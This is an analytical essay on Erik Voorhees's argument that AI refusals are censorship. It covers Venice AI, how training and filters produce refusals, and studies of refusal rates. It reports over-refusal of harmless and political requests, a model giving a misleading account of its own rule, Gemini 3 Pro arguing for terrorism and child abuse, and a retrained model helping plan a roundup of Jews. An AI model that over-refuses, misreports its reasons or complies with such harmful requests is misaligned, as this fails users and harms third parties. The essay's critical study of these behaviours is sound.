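# Erik Voorhees's argument that AI safety filters and refusals are censorship

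## Who Erik Voorhees is, what Venice offers and how a chatbot comes to refuse

Erik Voorhees is an American cryptocurrency entrepreneur and the founder of Venice, a chatbot service that competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. He argues that the leading chatbots refuse too often, and that their refusals impose a company's values on adults who can judge for themselves. In the essay he published when Venice opened, which Axios quoted, he complained of "weird, creepy, paternalistic censorship, and it's getting worse", and asked whether people were talking to an AI or to "a multi-billion dollar bias simulator". A refusal here is a reply that declines all or part of a request. Paternalism means limiting people's choices without their consent, for their own good. Voorhees objects both to how often chatbots refuse and to why they do it, and a reader could agree with him about the first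 but not the second.

### From money to mind

Voorhees, born in 1984, came across bitcoin in 2011, around the time he joined the Free State Project, a campaign to get libertarians to move to New Hampshire. In 2012 he launched SatoshiDice, a bitcoin gambling site that Reason's *Erik Voorhees* calls an "unregulated online casino". He sold it in 2013. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, then investigated him for selling shares in the site without registering them, and he paid $50,000 to settle.

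His best-known company before Venice was ShapeShift, an exchange for swapping one cryptocurrency for another. He started it in 2014, and at first it let customers trade without identifying themselves. According to the SEC (2024), ShapeShift took the other side of every trade, advertised itself as a crypto "vending machine" and at its peak handled at least 79 different assets. It gave up that business in early 2021 and announced that July that it was winding down its corporate structure. In March 2024, two months before Venice opened, ShapeShift agreed to pay $275,000 to settle the charge that it had acted as an unregistered dealer, without admitting or denying the findings. Both cases concerned registration, and so whether he should have asked permission first, and "permissionless" is one of his favourite words for what AI ought to be.

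The political idea behind Venice is older than the company. At a bitcoin conference in Texas in March 2015, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Erik Voorhees*, he called for separating money and state, as church and state had been separated. He said that authorities once told people what to worship and how, and that societies came to see that the state should not control something so personal. Money shapes a life at least as much as religion does, he argued, yet governments keep a monopoly on it. He wanted currencies to compete for the same reason that "we allow multiple churches to exist."

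When Venice opened on 10 May 2024, Voorhees published the essay "The Separation of Mind and State", which extends earlier arguments for limiting state power to machine intelligence. He repeated the argument a year later in an interview with Chris (2025), in *Brainstorm, Summarize Documents, Research, Write, and Edit Your Text in Seconds*. He starts with the separation of church and state. In the 1990s the "cypherpunks", activists who wanted strong encryption in private hands, tried to separate language from the state, and Bitcoin's pioneers tried to do the same for money. Voorhees reasons that if people reject monopolies over religion, speech and money, they should reject one over intelligence too, and he thinks this fight may be the most important of his generation.

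The last step is looser than the others, because a state that prints the only legal currency holds its monopoly by law, whereas OpenAI and Google are private companies that wrote their own rules on what a chatbot may answer. Voorhees has two ways of closing this gap. First, in the 2025 interview he objects to control by "any specific group of people", which includes companies as well as governments. Second, he predicts that the state will get involved. At the launch he told DL News, in *Former Circle policy VP joins Bitcoiner Erik Voorhees in new AI venture*, that regulation and licensing were coming for AI and would be "detrimental to civilisational progress". If a licence one day dictated what a model could say, the parallel with the established church would be close.

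Voorhees's own example, the separation of church and state, raises a further difficulty. Separation let people choose a church, or none, while every church stayed free to keep its doctrine. By that standard, a cautious chatbot does no wrong as long as its users can go elsewhere, and Venice is one alternative. The example gives good support to a right to choose between chatbots, but much less to the complaint that a particular chatbot is too strict. For that complaint, Voorhees relies on other arguments, chiefly that a conversation with a machine has no victim.

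### The service and the money behind it

At launch Venice had six employees, according to The Block's *ShapeShift founder Erik Voorhees launches generative AI platform Venice* (2024), and offered text conversation and image generation. It ran open-weight models rather than building its own large model. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that others can run and alter them. Axios reported that the app's model came from Nous, one such developer. Venice's chief operating officer, Teana Baker-Taylor, described the company to DL News as "just a front end" that gave ordinary people access to models that were already publicly available.

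Venice stores chat history in the user's browser and keeps no copy on its servers. A question travels through an encrypted relay to a computer that runs the model, and the answer returns the same way. That computer has to read the question to answer it but, according to Axios, does not receive the sender's identity. Voorhees told Chris that Venice knows a user's email address and internet address but not the content of the conversation, and that it purges the text once the model has processed it. Privacy and refusals are separate in principle, since a company could keep no records and still refuse many requests, but a service without transcripts cannot review past conversations for misuse.

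Subscribers got unlimited use and two controls that directly affect refusals. They could edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. They could also switch off Safe Mode, a setting that limits adult images.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026), by July 2026 Venice had grown to about 45 employees and more than 3.5 million registered users, and offered more than 200 models for text, images, audio and video. It removes many of the content filters found in competing products but keeps some safeguards against illegal activity. Its models now include closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, although Venice markets itself as an alternative to those companies' products.

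Voorhees has a large financial interest in his argument. In 2024 he was Venice's sole investor and told DL News that it had "no need for external funding". In January 2025 the company launched a cryptocurrency token, VVV. Cointelegraph put its total supply at 100 million. Anyone who holds 1 per cent of the tokens that have been locked up, or "staked", receives 1 per cent of the capacity that Venice sells to outside programs. Venice also spends part of its revenue buying and destroying tokens. Both arrangements tie the token's price to demand for Venice's answers.

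On 1 July 2026 the company announced its first outside funding, $65 million at an equity valuation of $1 billion, in a round led by the crypto investment firm Dragonfly. Voorhees set out the terms in a thread on X, which The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* (2026) reported. The investors received 8.98 per cent of the equity, a grant of 1.5 million VVV and the right to buy another 5 million over eight years, for about $66.5 million if they buy them all. Venice still held more than 30 million tokens out of a supply of just over 80 million, and the token's price had risen more than 700 per cent since the start of the year. Voorhees said neither the company nor its team had sold any tokens. He wanted to use the capital to reach "at least a few hundred million people".

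Everyone annoyed by a ChatGPT refusal is therefore a possible customer for Voorhees. That does not make him wrong, and the companies he criticises also have money at stake in their filters. But his account of how rival chatbots behave comes from a competitor. On the podcast Unchained in 2024, for instance, he and Baker-Taylor cited a chatbot's refusal to draw white people as a sign of how absurd the industry had become. A single vivid failure is good advertising but weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

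### Four places where a company shapes an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time. At each step, the model uses its parameters, which are billions of numbers, to calculate how likely each possible next piece is. Those numbers usually contain no list of forbidden topics. The company behind the chatbot has a content policy, its written rules on what the model may produce and what users may do with it. It can apply those rules through its choice of training data, training that rewards some answers over others, the system prompt, and safety filters, which are separate software that checks requests or outputs and blocks some of them.

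Someone about to scrub a bathroom might ask a chatbot which cleaning products they should never mix, and what happens if they do. The correct answer, printed on many bottles, is that mixing bleach with ammonia gives off toxic chloramine fumes, and mixing it with acids, including some toilet cleaners, gives off chlorine gas. But a person who wanted to make a toxic gas would use many of the same words as this harmless request.

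The model first learns from an enormous collection of text that the company chooses. Suppose the engineers, worried about chemical weapons, remove every document that discusses toxic gases in any detail. They may well also remove many household safety leaflets. The model will probably still answer the bathroom question, but its answer may be vague or leave out the acids. The model hasn't refused, and the user can't tell that the company's choice made the answer worse.

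A model fresh from this stage continues text and does not reliably behave like an assistant. So the company trains it further on examples of good replies and then, commonly, on comparisons. People look at two replies to the same request and pick the better one; some companies have another AI model do the picking, with written rules to go by. A scoring program learns to predict the choices. In the standard version it gives each reply a score *r*, and the chance that a judge prefers reply A to reply B is

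1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If judges prefer a cautious reply to a direct one three times out of four, the cautious reply scores about 1.1 points higher. The company then adjusts the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The scoring program has to generalise from the cases it was trained on. If judges often marked down direct answers about poisonous gas, it may learn to mark down any direct answer that mentions bleach and fumes. The chatbot then declines the bathroom question, or gives a short lecture on safety and suggests asking a professional. Refusing a request that is harmless or that the company's own rules allow is called over-refusal, and it can happen without anyone at the company wanting it.

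The system prompt is easier to understand because it is written in plain language. The company might tell the model to give no information about producing hazardous substances. A model that takes this literally will refuse to answer the cleaner. A softer instruction, such as to keep answers about chemicals general, would produce a reply that looks complete but omits the product names. The user normally sees neither instruction. Image services can also rewrite the request before the image model receives it, and the user then sees only a picture that differs from what they asked for.

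Safety filters are separate from the chatbot's main model. One may check the question before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer as it comes out. Each is typically a smaller model that estimates how likely a text is to break the rules, and the company sets the threshold for blocking. Either filter could block the bathroom question, and the user would get a stock message or see an answer vanish halfway through. Some services instead pass the conversation to a more cautious model, which the user may not notice.

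Even a good filter of this kind blocks mostly harmless requests if real misuse is rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 of a million requests are dangerous, and that a filter stops 95 per cent of those and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the rest. It blocks 950 dangerous requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so over 90 per cent of the requests it blocks are harmless. A company can raise the filter's threshold to block fewer harmless requests, but more dangerous ones will then get through.

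This matters for the charge that refusals impose values. When a model declines a topic that the company's content policy forbids, the refusal expresses the company's judgement about what its users should have. But if the policy allows the bathroom question and a filter blocks it anyway, the refusal is a mistake by the company's own standards. The company still chose how many such mistakes to tolerate, and Voorhees could fairly call that a value judgement too, though it is different from deciding what adults ought to think. The two kinds of refusal can look identical to the user.

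Venice has more control at some of the four places than at others. With an open-weight model, it writes the system prompt or lets the subscriber write one, and it decides which filters to run. It can also choose a version that someone has retrained to refuse less. Voorhees told Chris that Venice tests models for censorship before offering them and leaves some out, and he praised the team behind Dolphin, a family of models retrained in this way. But retraining a model to refuse less does not by itself restore facts that the original developer left out of the data, and whoever retrains it also decides which answers to reward. Closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic keep the training those companies gave them, including the refusals, when people use them through Venice. An "uncensored" model is one that someone has trained or configured to refuse little. The label has no agreed standard, and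 it applies to some of Venice's more than 200 models more than to others.

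## Voorhees's case that refusals are censorship

Voorhees first made the accusation in May 2024, when he complained of "paternalistic censorship" in his launch essay for Venice. In his launch thread of 10 May, quoted in CoinDesk's *Erik Voorhees: Merging Crypto and AI* (2024), he promised that Venice would not "inject bias, safetyism, or political propaganda". Safetyism is a disapproving word for putting safety ahead of everything else. He gave his reasons in the April 2025 interview with Chris. His answers were short, and he said he did not care to address people who worry about safety at the expense of free speech, so he left some of the links between his reasons unstated. Put in order, they form an argument with five steps.

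1. Talk between a person and a machine wrongs nobody. In April 2025 Voorhees said that such speech, however distasteful, "cannot be unethical, because there is no victim".
2. Creating content is a separate act from using it. In the same interview he accepted that bad actors might go on to do harm with what a model writes, but he held that creating the content harms no one.
3. The risk of misuse is therefore no better a reason to limit what people write with a machine than to limit what they write with a pencil. The pencil is his own comparison, also from April 2025.
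4. No authority is fit to decide what counts as misinformation. When Chris raised the subject, Voorhees replied "checked by whom?" and said that truth comes from free competition between ideas.
5. The user should therefore set the boundaries. The thoughts people develop with a machine, he said in April 2025, are not Venice's "business to regulate and censor".

If all five are right, nobody except the user has anything at stake in a conversation, and a company that declines a request is overruling an adult about that adult's own affairs. Offering a model that doesn't do this would then be a way to respect users. Venice says on its website that machine intelligence should respect "the sovereignty of those who use it". According to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (2026), the company stresses that it treats users as adults. The idea has some appeal among Venice's competitors too. In October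 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended a plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT by writing that his company was "not the elected moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported.

Treating users as adults assumes that they are adults. Voorhees advertised that anyone could start using Venice in under five seconds without an account. With so little information, Venice can't distinguish a 40-year-old from a 14-year-old, and it treats both as adults.

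### How far the no-victim claim reaches

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. Voorhees's claim about victims applies much the same test to chatbots, and much of what people do with them easily passes. Someone who writes an obscene story with a chatbot and shows it to nobody has harmed nobody else. But Voorhees's claim covers any exchange with a machine, and Venice also generates images. Many people would say that a fake nude of a classmate wrongs the classmate as soon as it exists. Users can also get hurt, for instance when someone in a crisis gets replies from a model that support their worst idea.

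Most other harm comes later, when somebody acts on the answer. A novelist, a chemistry student and a bored teenager might all look up how to build a bomb without building one. On Voorhees's reasoning, the wrong begins with the person who builds it. Mill also separated words from deeds, but he considered the setting. He thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the authorities could punish a man for saying the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. By that standard, a general account of how explosives work is very different from step-by-step help for someone who has just named a target, but Voorhees's rule that creating content is harmless applies equally to both.

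The pencil comparison works best where users could have done the writing themselves. Unlike a pencil, a language model supplies facts and wording, and sometimes the one step the user was missing, which makes it more like a ghostwriter or a tutor. People hold a tutor partly responsible for what he knowingly helps a pupil do. So the comparison is a good defence of letting a model write a rude limerick, but a weaker defence of letting it produce anything the user could not have produced alone. How much weaker depends on what the model adds to what the user could find in a library or with a search engine, and that varies with the subject and the model.

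"Checked by whom?" is a fair question, because fact-checkers make mistakes and have their own politics, but it applies to only some refusals. Refusing to write a fraudulent email, for example, involves no judgment about what is true. And a chatbot answering a factual question can't simply leave the matter to competition between ideas, because even listing several views requires choosing which ones to include. Voorhees has in mind competition between chatbots, and between chatbots and everything else people read. Like his church example, this supports having a choice of chatbots more than it supports a complaint about a strict one.

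### Whom a refusal protects

A refusal is paternalistic only if the company is acting for the user's own good. A company may also refuse, even foolishly, to protect somebody else, or it may refuse to protect itself from bad headlines. Voorhees's no-victim claim matters here because, if no conversation could lead to harm for anybody else, a company could refuse only out of concern for the user or for itself.

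Voorhees's best case is an adult who asks for an erotic story about two fictional adults. The characters don't exist, the reader has asked for the story, and a company that withholds it because such reading is bad for people is plainly being paternalistic. But companies also have other motives. Altman compared the leeway he wanted for adults to that of R-rated films, with precautions for younger users. OpenAI dropped the plan in March 2026 amid concerns from investors and its own teams about safety measures, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026), which described an industry retreating from legal, safety and reputational risks. A company that fears its age checks will fail is trying to protect children, and the adult loses the story as a side effect, while a company worried about its investors is protecting itself. The adult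 may reasonably resent all of this, but "paternalistic" describes only part of it, and "timid" would often be more accurate.

A satire of a politician is harder to classify. The user needs no protection from a joke he asked for, so refusing to write it is hardly paternalistic. The politician may dislike the joke, but people in a free country generally accept mockery as part of the job. The company might worry that readers will take an invented quotation for a real one. That is a concern for other people, but it is also exactly the kind of judgement open to the question "checked by whom?" Or the company might want to avoid a row. In that case it is limiting political speech for its own comfort, and Voorhees has good reason to be angry, even though he has chosen the wrong adjective. It would be worse if the chatbot mocked one party's leaders and declined to mock the other's, because the company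 would then be taking sides, whether it meant to or not.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for an email that poses as a bank and asks for the recipient's password. Refusing protects the recipient rather than the user, so it isn't paternalistic. Voorhees could correctly say that the text harms nobody until the user sends it, but sending it takes a few seconds, and a convincing message is much of what a fraudster needs. A bank's security trainer might want the same email to show to staff, and refusing the trainer would be a mistake, though the refusal would still be meant to protect other people.

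Venice seems to accept some of this. SiliconANGLE reported that the company concedes its lighter limits invite questions about misuse. Venice also keeps safeguards against illegal activity. If creating content never harmed anyone, those safeguards could only serve to keep the company out of legal trouble or protect its reputation, and its larger rivals have the same two reasons for their own.

Users can rarely do this sorting for themselves, because a stock refusal often gives no reason. Voorhees is right to complain about secrecy. In an undated launch text on hunted.space, he objects that the major platforms restrict their models' output under "opaque content policies". The Advocates of Self-Government's *Can a Privacy-Based Ecosystem Unlock the Self-Governed Mind?* quotes him as saying that iron bars on a cage injure, while invisible ones are "insidious". By that measure, an open refusal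 is less troubling than a hidden limit, because the user knows about it and can ask elsewhere. A model that quietly leaves something out is closer to the invisible cage. But a company could answer this complaint by publishing its rules and giving reasons, without refusing any less.

### Whether a private company can censor

Censorship in the strict sense means that someone with power over other people, usually a state, stops them from publishing or reading something. People also use the word more loosely, for anyone who controls a medium and excludes material because of what it says. Voorhees uses it loosely, and Venice more loosely still. The company advertises a "censorship refusal rate" of 2.20 per cent for one of its own models, in a description quoted in Ludditus' blog post *Venice, Wyoming*. If every refusal counts as censorship, including a refusal to write the fake bank email, then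 the claim that refusals are censorship is true by definition, but it is no longer much of a criticism, because some censorship would then be good.

The obvious objection, on the strict definition, is that a private firm doesn't censor anyone by declining to write something, just as a newspaper doesn't by returning a letter or a printer by turning down a job. The user who wanted the satire loses the chatbot's help, but he can still write it himself or ask another chatbot. Venice's website claims that the big providers "restrict what you're permitted to know", but declining to tell people something is different from forbidding them to find out.

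A German ruling gives this objection some legal support. According to Techdirt's *generative ai* (2026), a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google because the AI summaries above its search results had falsely tied two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, unlike a list of links to other people's pages. If a model's answers are the company's own words, then a company that declines to answer is choosing what to say, as any author does. It may also be liable for what the model does say, whereas a pencil maker isn't liable for what people write with its pencils. But the ruling concerned false statements of fact, and one injunction from a regional court doesn't settle how the law will treat chatbots in general.

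Voorhees replies that the large firms are too close to governments for their rules to count as purely private. On Unchained in May 2024, he and Teana Baker-Taylor warned that companies might censor their models to please the Chinese government and get into its market. The launch text adds that the big services share users' prompts with governments. That second charge is about surveillance, which by July 2026 he was calling the industry's defining risk, but a company that hands over data may still have written its own rules on refusals. The warning about China is more relevant, because a private company that refuses after an official has threatened it is carrying out state censorship. But the warning describes what companies might do. Voorhees would need to show that a government was behind a particular refusal, which would be hard to do for most refusals to write erotica.

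Qwen 2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a real example of what Voorhees fears, a state shaping what a private company's model will say. Willison (2024) noted that its developers had trained it with the Chinese government's censorship in mind. The example is also awkward for Venice, because Voorhees offers open-weight models as the way to avoid censorship, and his launch text lists Qwen among the models that Venice has integrated.

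He also answers that he wants alternatives to exist, which does not depend on who is close to whom. In the interview with Chris, he called the existence of uncensored technology "categorically virtuous". On a Delphi Digital podcast in October 2024, he said that one of the biggest dangers to humanity would be people letting themselves be convinced that open-source AI is too dangerous, leading governments to outlaw or heavily restrict it. A law against models that answer freely would come much closer to censorship in the strict sense than any refusal by ChatGPT does. Someone can fear such a law without thinking that OpenAI has wronged anybody.

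However, the two answers are in tension, because more good alternatives leave any one company with less power over what people can read or write. According to CFi.CN, Voorhees said in July 2026 that Venice had come close to ChatGPT in capability. If so, a user who dislikes ChatGPT's refusals can easily leave, and the charge of censorship is weaker than when he first made it.

### The values that remain when the refusals go

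Reducing a model's refusals may not make it neutral. Training shapes a model's answers as well as its refusals, and retraining it to refuse less may leave most of its answers unchanged. CoinDesk introduced Venice as a "more neutral" alternative to ChatGPT and Claude, and Voorhees's promise not to inject bias also suggests neutrality. A model can express sexist and racist views without refusing anything, and the notes to the 2024 Unchained episode list the difficulty of dealing with such views in language models among its topics.

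404 Media tested an early model from the Dolphin family, whose makers Voorhees has praised, by asking for a plan to round up all the Jews in the United States. ChatGPT refused the same request. The Dolphin model first explained why the question was a bad one, but when the reporter pressed it, it suggested which government agencies would have to work together. Its developer had removed much of its tendency to refuse, but the model still lectured the user on morality before complying.

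Voorhees can answer part of this by defending user control instead of neutrality. His launch text promises only that Venice gives access to models "without adding extra restrictions", a more careful claim than the website's promise of creating "without limits". Venice's subscribers can also rewrite the system prompt and tell a model to argue like a socialist or a libertarian, or to leave out the moral commentary. This lets users set some of the boundaries themselves, as Voorhees thinks they should. But they can only correct a slant they have noticed, and a slanted answer can be harder to notice than a refusal because it may look like any other answer until someone asks the same question about a different politician or group and compares the replies.

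## Do filters impose company values? The Gemini images and tests of refusals

In February 2024, about three weeks after Google launched image generation in its chatbot, Gemini, the chatbot was producing both slanted answers and refusals. The slant was easy to see because it was in pictures. Users who asked for America's founding fathers got pictures of Black men, and others got a female pope. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) also reported that Gemini drew gay couples for people who had asked for straight ones. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* described racially diverse German soldiers of the 1930s. Some users couldn't get pictures of white people at all. "You straight up refuse to depict white people," the technology writer Ben Thompson told Gemini's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, on X.

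Most of the anger came from the right, and Elon Musk called the errors "racist and anti-civilizational". On Wednesday 21 February Google admitted that Gemini was "missing the mark". On Thursday it stopped the chatbot from generating pictures of people, and on Friday one of its senior vice presidents published an explanation.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) described two separate faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range is clearly wrong. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and was refusing harmless requests that it treated as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should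 get exactly what they asked for.

### Which fault supports Voorhees

The added diversity is the better evidence for Voorhees's charge that companies impose their values. Someone at Google decided how people should look in images when the prompt didn't specify, and Krawczyk defended that decision as a matter of principle. According to BGR's *Google Gemini Product Lead's Resurfaced Tweets May Explain The Chatbot's 'Forced Diversity'*, he wrote that Google designs its image tools "to reflect our global user base" and would continue to do so for open-ended requests. Platformer reported that Gemini added diversity by rewriting users' prompts, and that OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3, had done the same inside ChatGPT.

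Leaving the model alone would also have been a choice, though. A request for a picture of a chief executive mentions neither race nor sex, so an uncorrected model draws whoever was most common in its training pictures. *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (Anchorage Daily News, 2024) describes a Washington Post investigation that tested Stable Diffusion XL, an open-source image model. Asked for a person receiving social services, the model showed only non-white people, most of them darker-skinned, although 63 per cent of food stamp recipients in the United States were white. Google was correcting a real fault, and a service that makes no such correction passes the fault on to its users.

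Google mistakenly applied the correction to historical images. The resulting pictures of racially diverse Nazis served no one's political programme. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that Google's staff probably hadn't had the resources to do it properly in the time available. The general rule was a value judgement, but the absurd results seem to have come from poor testing.

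The refusals also look like a result of poor testing. Google said its own rules allowed the requests and the model was refusing too much, and Platformer also thought a bug was more likely than a policy. Raghavan had an obvious interest in saying so. The complaints were about refusals to draw white people, which is some evidence about the company even if nobody intended them. Google's testers seem to have missed the problem because they looked harder for pictures with too little variety than for requests the model wrongly refused. Raghavan's explanation doesn't answer that criticism, though it is milder than a charge of deliberate bias.

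Voorhees does not seem to have posted about Gemini by name. The closest he came was in May 2024, three months after the Gemini images incident, when he and Baker-Taylor complained on the podcast about refusals to draw white people. The Unchained notes give this as an example of chatbots being "absurdly politically correct" but do not name the product. They probably meant Gemini. If so, they were complaining about a fault that Google had disowned, and did not bring up the one that its product lead had defended.

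Refusals over taste can support Voorhees's argument better than the Gemini images do. An essay in Time, which Reason excerpted, reported that ChatGPT and Gemini called Lenny Bruce "groundbreaking" when asked about him, but it also used his material as an example of what leading AI systems treat as harmful. Bruce was an American comedian who was arrested and convicted for his obscene routines and posthumously pardoned in 2003. He is long dead and his routines endanger nobody, so a company that trains a model to avoid them is making a judgement about taste. One example isn't enough to show how often this happens, which would require asking many questions and counting the refusals.

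### Criticising governments

In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, counted how often models refuse political requests. In March 2026, researchers put seven requests to ten commercial models. Two of the requests, for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, asked for political criticism. The targets were leaders and institutions in ten places. Five (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively punish criticism of the authorities, and five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) don't. The researchers sent each request five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia.

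On average the models refused 14 per cent of the requests for criticism about the permissive places and 34 per cent of those about the restrictive ones. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
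| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |

In the study's separate comparison about Taiwan, the figures for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models don't match these, apparently because the labels were mixed up, but the totals are consistent.

The researchers switched off the cloud services' safety filters and told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly, so the refusals probably come from the models' training. A limerick that contained no criticism counted as a refusal, which is fair because the user had asked for satire. People who checked a sample of 390 replies by hand agreed with the automatic labels 97 per cent of the time.

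These results are good evidence for Voorhees. Mocking a head of state is among the most strongly protected kinds of speech, and an Australian who wants a rude flyer about the King of Thailand breaks no Thai law that applies to him. Some of the refusals were also misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, citing a rule against targeting any political leader, but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. As the Oversight Board warned, a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable, so a user who gets such a reply may wrongly believe that the rule exists.

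It is harder to say whose values these are. The Board said the cause could be the training text, the later training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture. The refusals about Xi would fit Voorhees's warning about companies that want to get into the Chinese market. But Gemini 3 Pro also refused every flyer against the King of Cambodia, and it is hard to believe that Google wanted those refusals in order to get into the Cambodian market. Nearly all its refusals about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs mentioned laws against insulting royalty. The model may have learned to treat the subject as dangerous from news stories in its training text about people jailed for such insults.

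Refusal rates also differ widely between models from the same company. Google made one model that never refused and another that refused 30 per cent of requests about restrictive places. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 refused 47.5 per cent of requests about Chile, Japan, Britain and the United States, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released within two months of it, refused 7.5 per cent. A company's values are unlikely to change that much in two months, so much of the difference probably comes from how each model's training turned out. Anthropic still chose to release a model that refused nearly half of these requests about democracies, and Voorhees can hold the company responsible for that choice.

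The table is awkward for Venice. Voorhees recommends open-weight models as the way round censorship, and the *Venice.ai Change Log* (2025) announced Llama 4 Maverick as one of the service's new models. But Llama and the two DeepSeek models, all open-weight, each refused at least 30 per cent of requests about restrictive places, while the two models that never refused are closed. Venice's subscribers can rewrite the system prompt, which may reduce refusals, but the Board's system prompt already told the models to comply.

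### The same question from another country, or another window

Two studies from 2026 by overlapping teams suggest that the answer to a question can depend on where and how someone asks it. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models for *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*. They wrote 1,118 sensitive queries on hate speech, politics, religion, sex and generally unsafe topics, translated them into 13 languages and sent them through connections in 12 countries. They counted outright refusals separately from "soft moderation", such as evasions, partial answers, ethical lectures and falsehoods.

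Soft moderation appeared in 14.3 per cent of replies in the German setting and 24.9 per cent in the Zulu one. Companies have no obvious reason to treat Zulu speakers as more in need of protection. The researchers suggested limited training data or intentional bias, and limited data seems much more likely. A model that is bad at Zulu may give vague answers, which a classifier could easily mistake for evasion. But weak Zulu can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated German political statements at a rate about 74 per cent higher when the queries came from India than when they came from Brazil.

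Values show more clearly in which topics the models moderate. Across all the models, hate speech and unsafe requests drew more moderation than politics or religion, which roughly fits the companies' stated reasons for refusing. Chinese models put more weight on politics and religion than the others did. DeepSeek's online service moderated a set of Chinese religious statements almost twenty times as often as GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. When the researchers ran DeepSeek's model locally, its rate of soft moderation was 15.2 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of the online version. Anyone who hosts the model therefore also gets whatever its Chinese developers trained into it.

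The second study, *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026), compared chatbots' websites with their programming interfaces, which other companies' software uses to connect to a model. In one week of October 2025, the researchers sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 by both routes. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the replies. It marked 18 per cent of each model's website replies as moderated, compared with 9 per cent of Gemini's replies and 13 per cent of GPT-5's through the programming interface.

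The direction of the difference is more believable than its size. A second automatic classifier also found more moderation on the websites, but its rates, 82 and 58 per cent, were several times higher than GPT-4o's. Automatic and human judges agreed on which reply was more moderated between 14 and 62 per cent of the time, so evasion can't be measured very precisely this way.

If the websites really are stricter, the Oversight Board's figures may understate the caution ordinary users meet, because the Board used programming interfaces. The extra caution would have to come from something the companies add around the model, such as a system prompt or a filter, and the researchers noted that neither company discloses a difference. That lack of disclosure is close to Voorhees's complaint about opaque policies. Venice could also truthfully tell customers that a Google model used through another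 company's software may be less guarded than the version on Google's own website.

### Whether refusals have been getting worse

In his May 2024 launch essay, Voorhees wrote that the censorship was "getting worse". To test that, someone would have to ask the leading models the same harmless questions year after year. The studies of governments, languages and websites each covered only one point in time, so they can't show a trend.

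The best evidence of change concerns harmful requests. For *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), Kowal, Timm and colleagues, who work at or with the AI safety group FAR.AI, told models to persuade a user of various claims and recorded whether they tried. In August 2025, even the most cautious model in the tests made an attempt in about a quarter of the unambiguously harmful cases, which included recruiting for terrorism. Six months later, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did.

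Google's Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, attempted about 90 per cent of the harmful requests when set to reason briefly before answering, up from 35 per cent for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When set to reason at length, it attempted about 25 per cent. It still attempted 75 per cent when given a plainer instruction, without the lines that described the task as research and urged the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Over the previous year, the share attempted had risen and fallen across successive versions of Gemini Pro, with no overall trend.

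On this test, at least, Gemini has become less likely to refuse, so it is "getting worse" only for people who want stricter filters, not in Voorhees's sense. He has a better case against OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 declined 15 to 20 per cent of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI, which earlier models had almost never refused. Someone who asks "checked by whom?" about misinformation will count a refusal to argue for a conspiracy theory as a loss. Most people will probably mind it less than a refusal to explain which cleaning products they shouldn't mix, and his claim has been neither proved nor disproved for everyday questions like that.

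Gemini 3 Pro's refusals are hard to read as a statement of what its company believes. In one test, the model refused all five times it was asked to write a flyer against the King of Cambodia. In the other, on its brief setting, it agreed to argue for nearly anything, including violence and the abuse of children. The two teams used different instructions, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but no reasonable content policy would treat the flyer as worse than arguments for violence or child abuse.

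### Venice's 2.2 per cent

Venice's advertised refusal rate of 2.2 per cent is for a model called Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition. In July 2025, *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* (2025), a notice from OpenRouter, compared it with 71 per cent for Claude and 64 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Venice's blog had published the 2.2 per cent figure a day earlier, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025).

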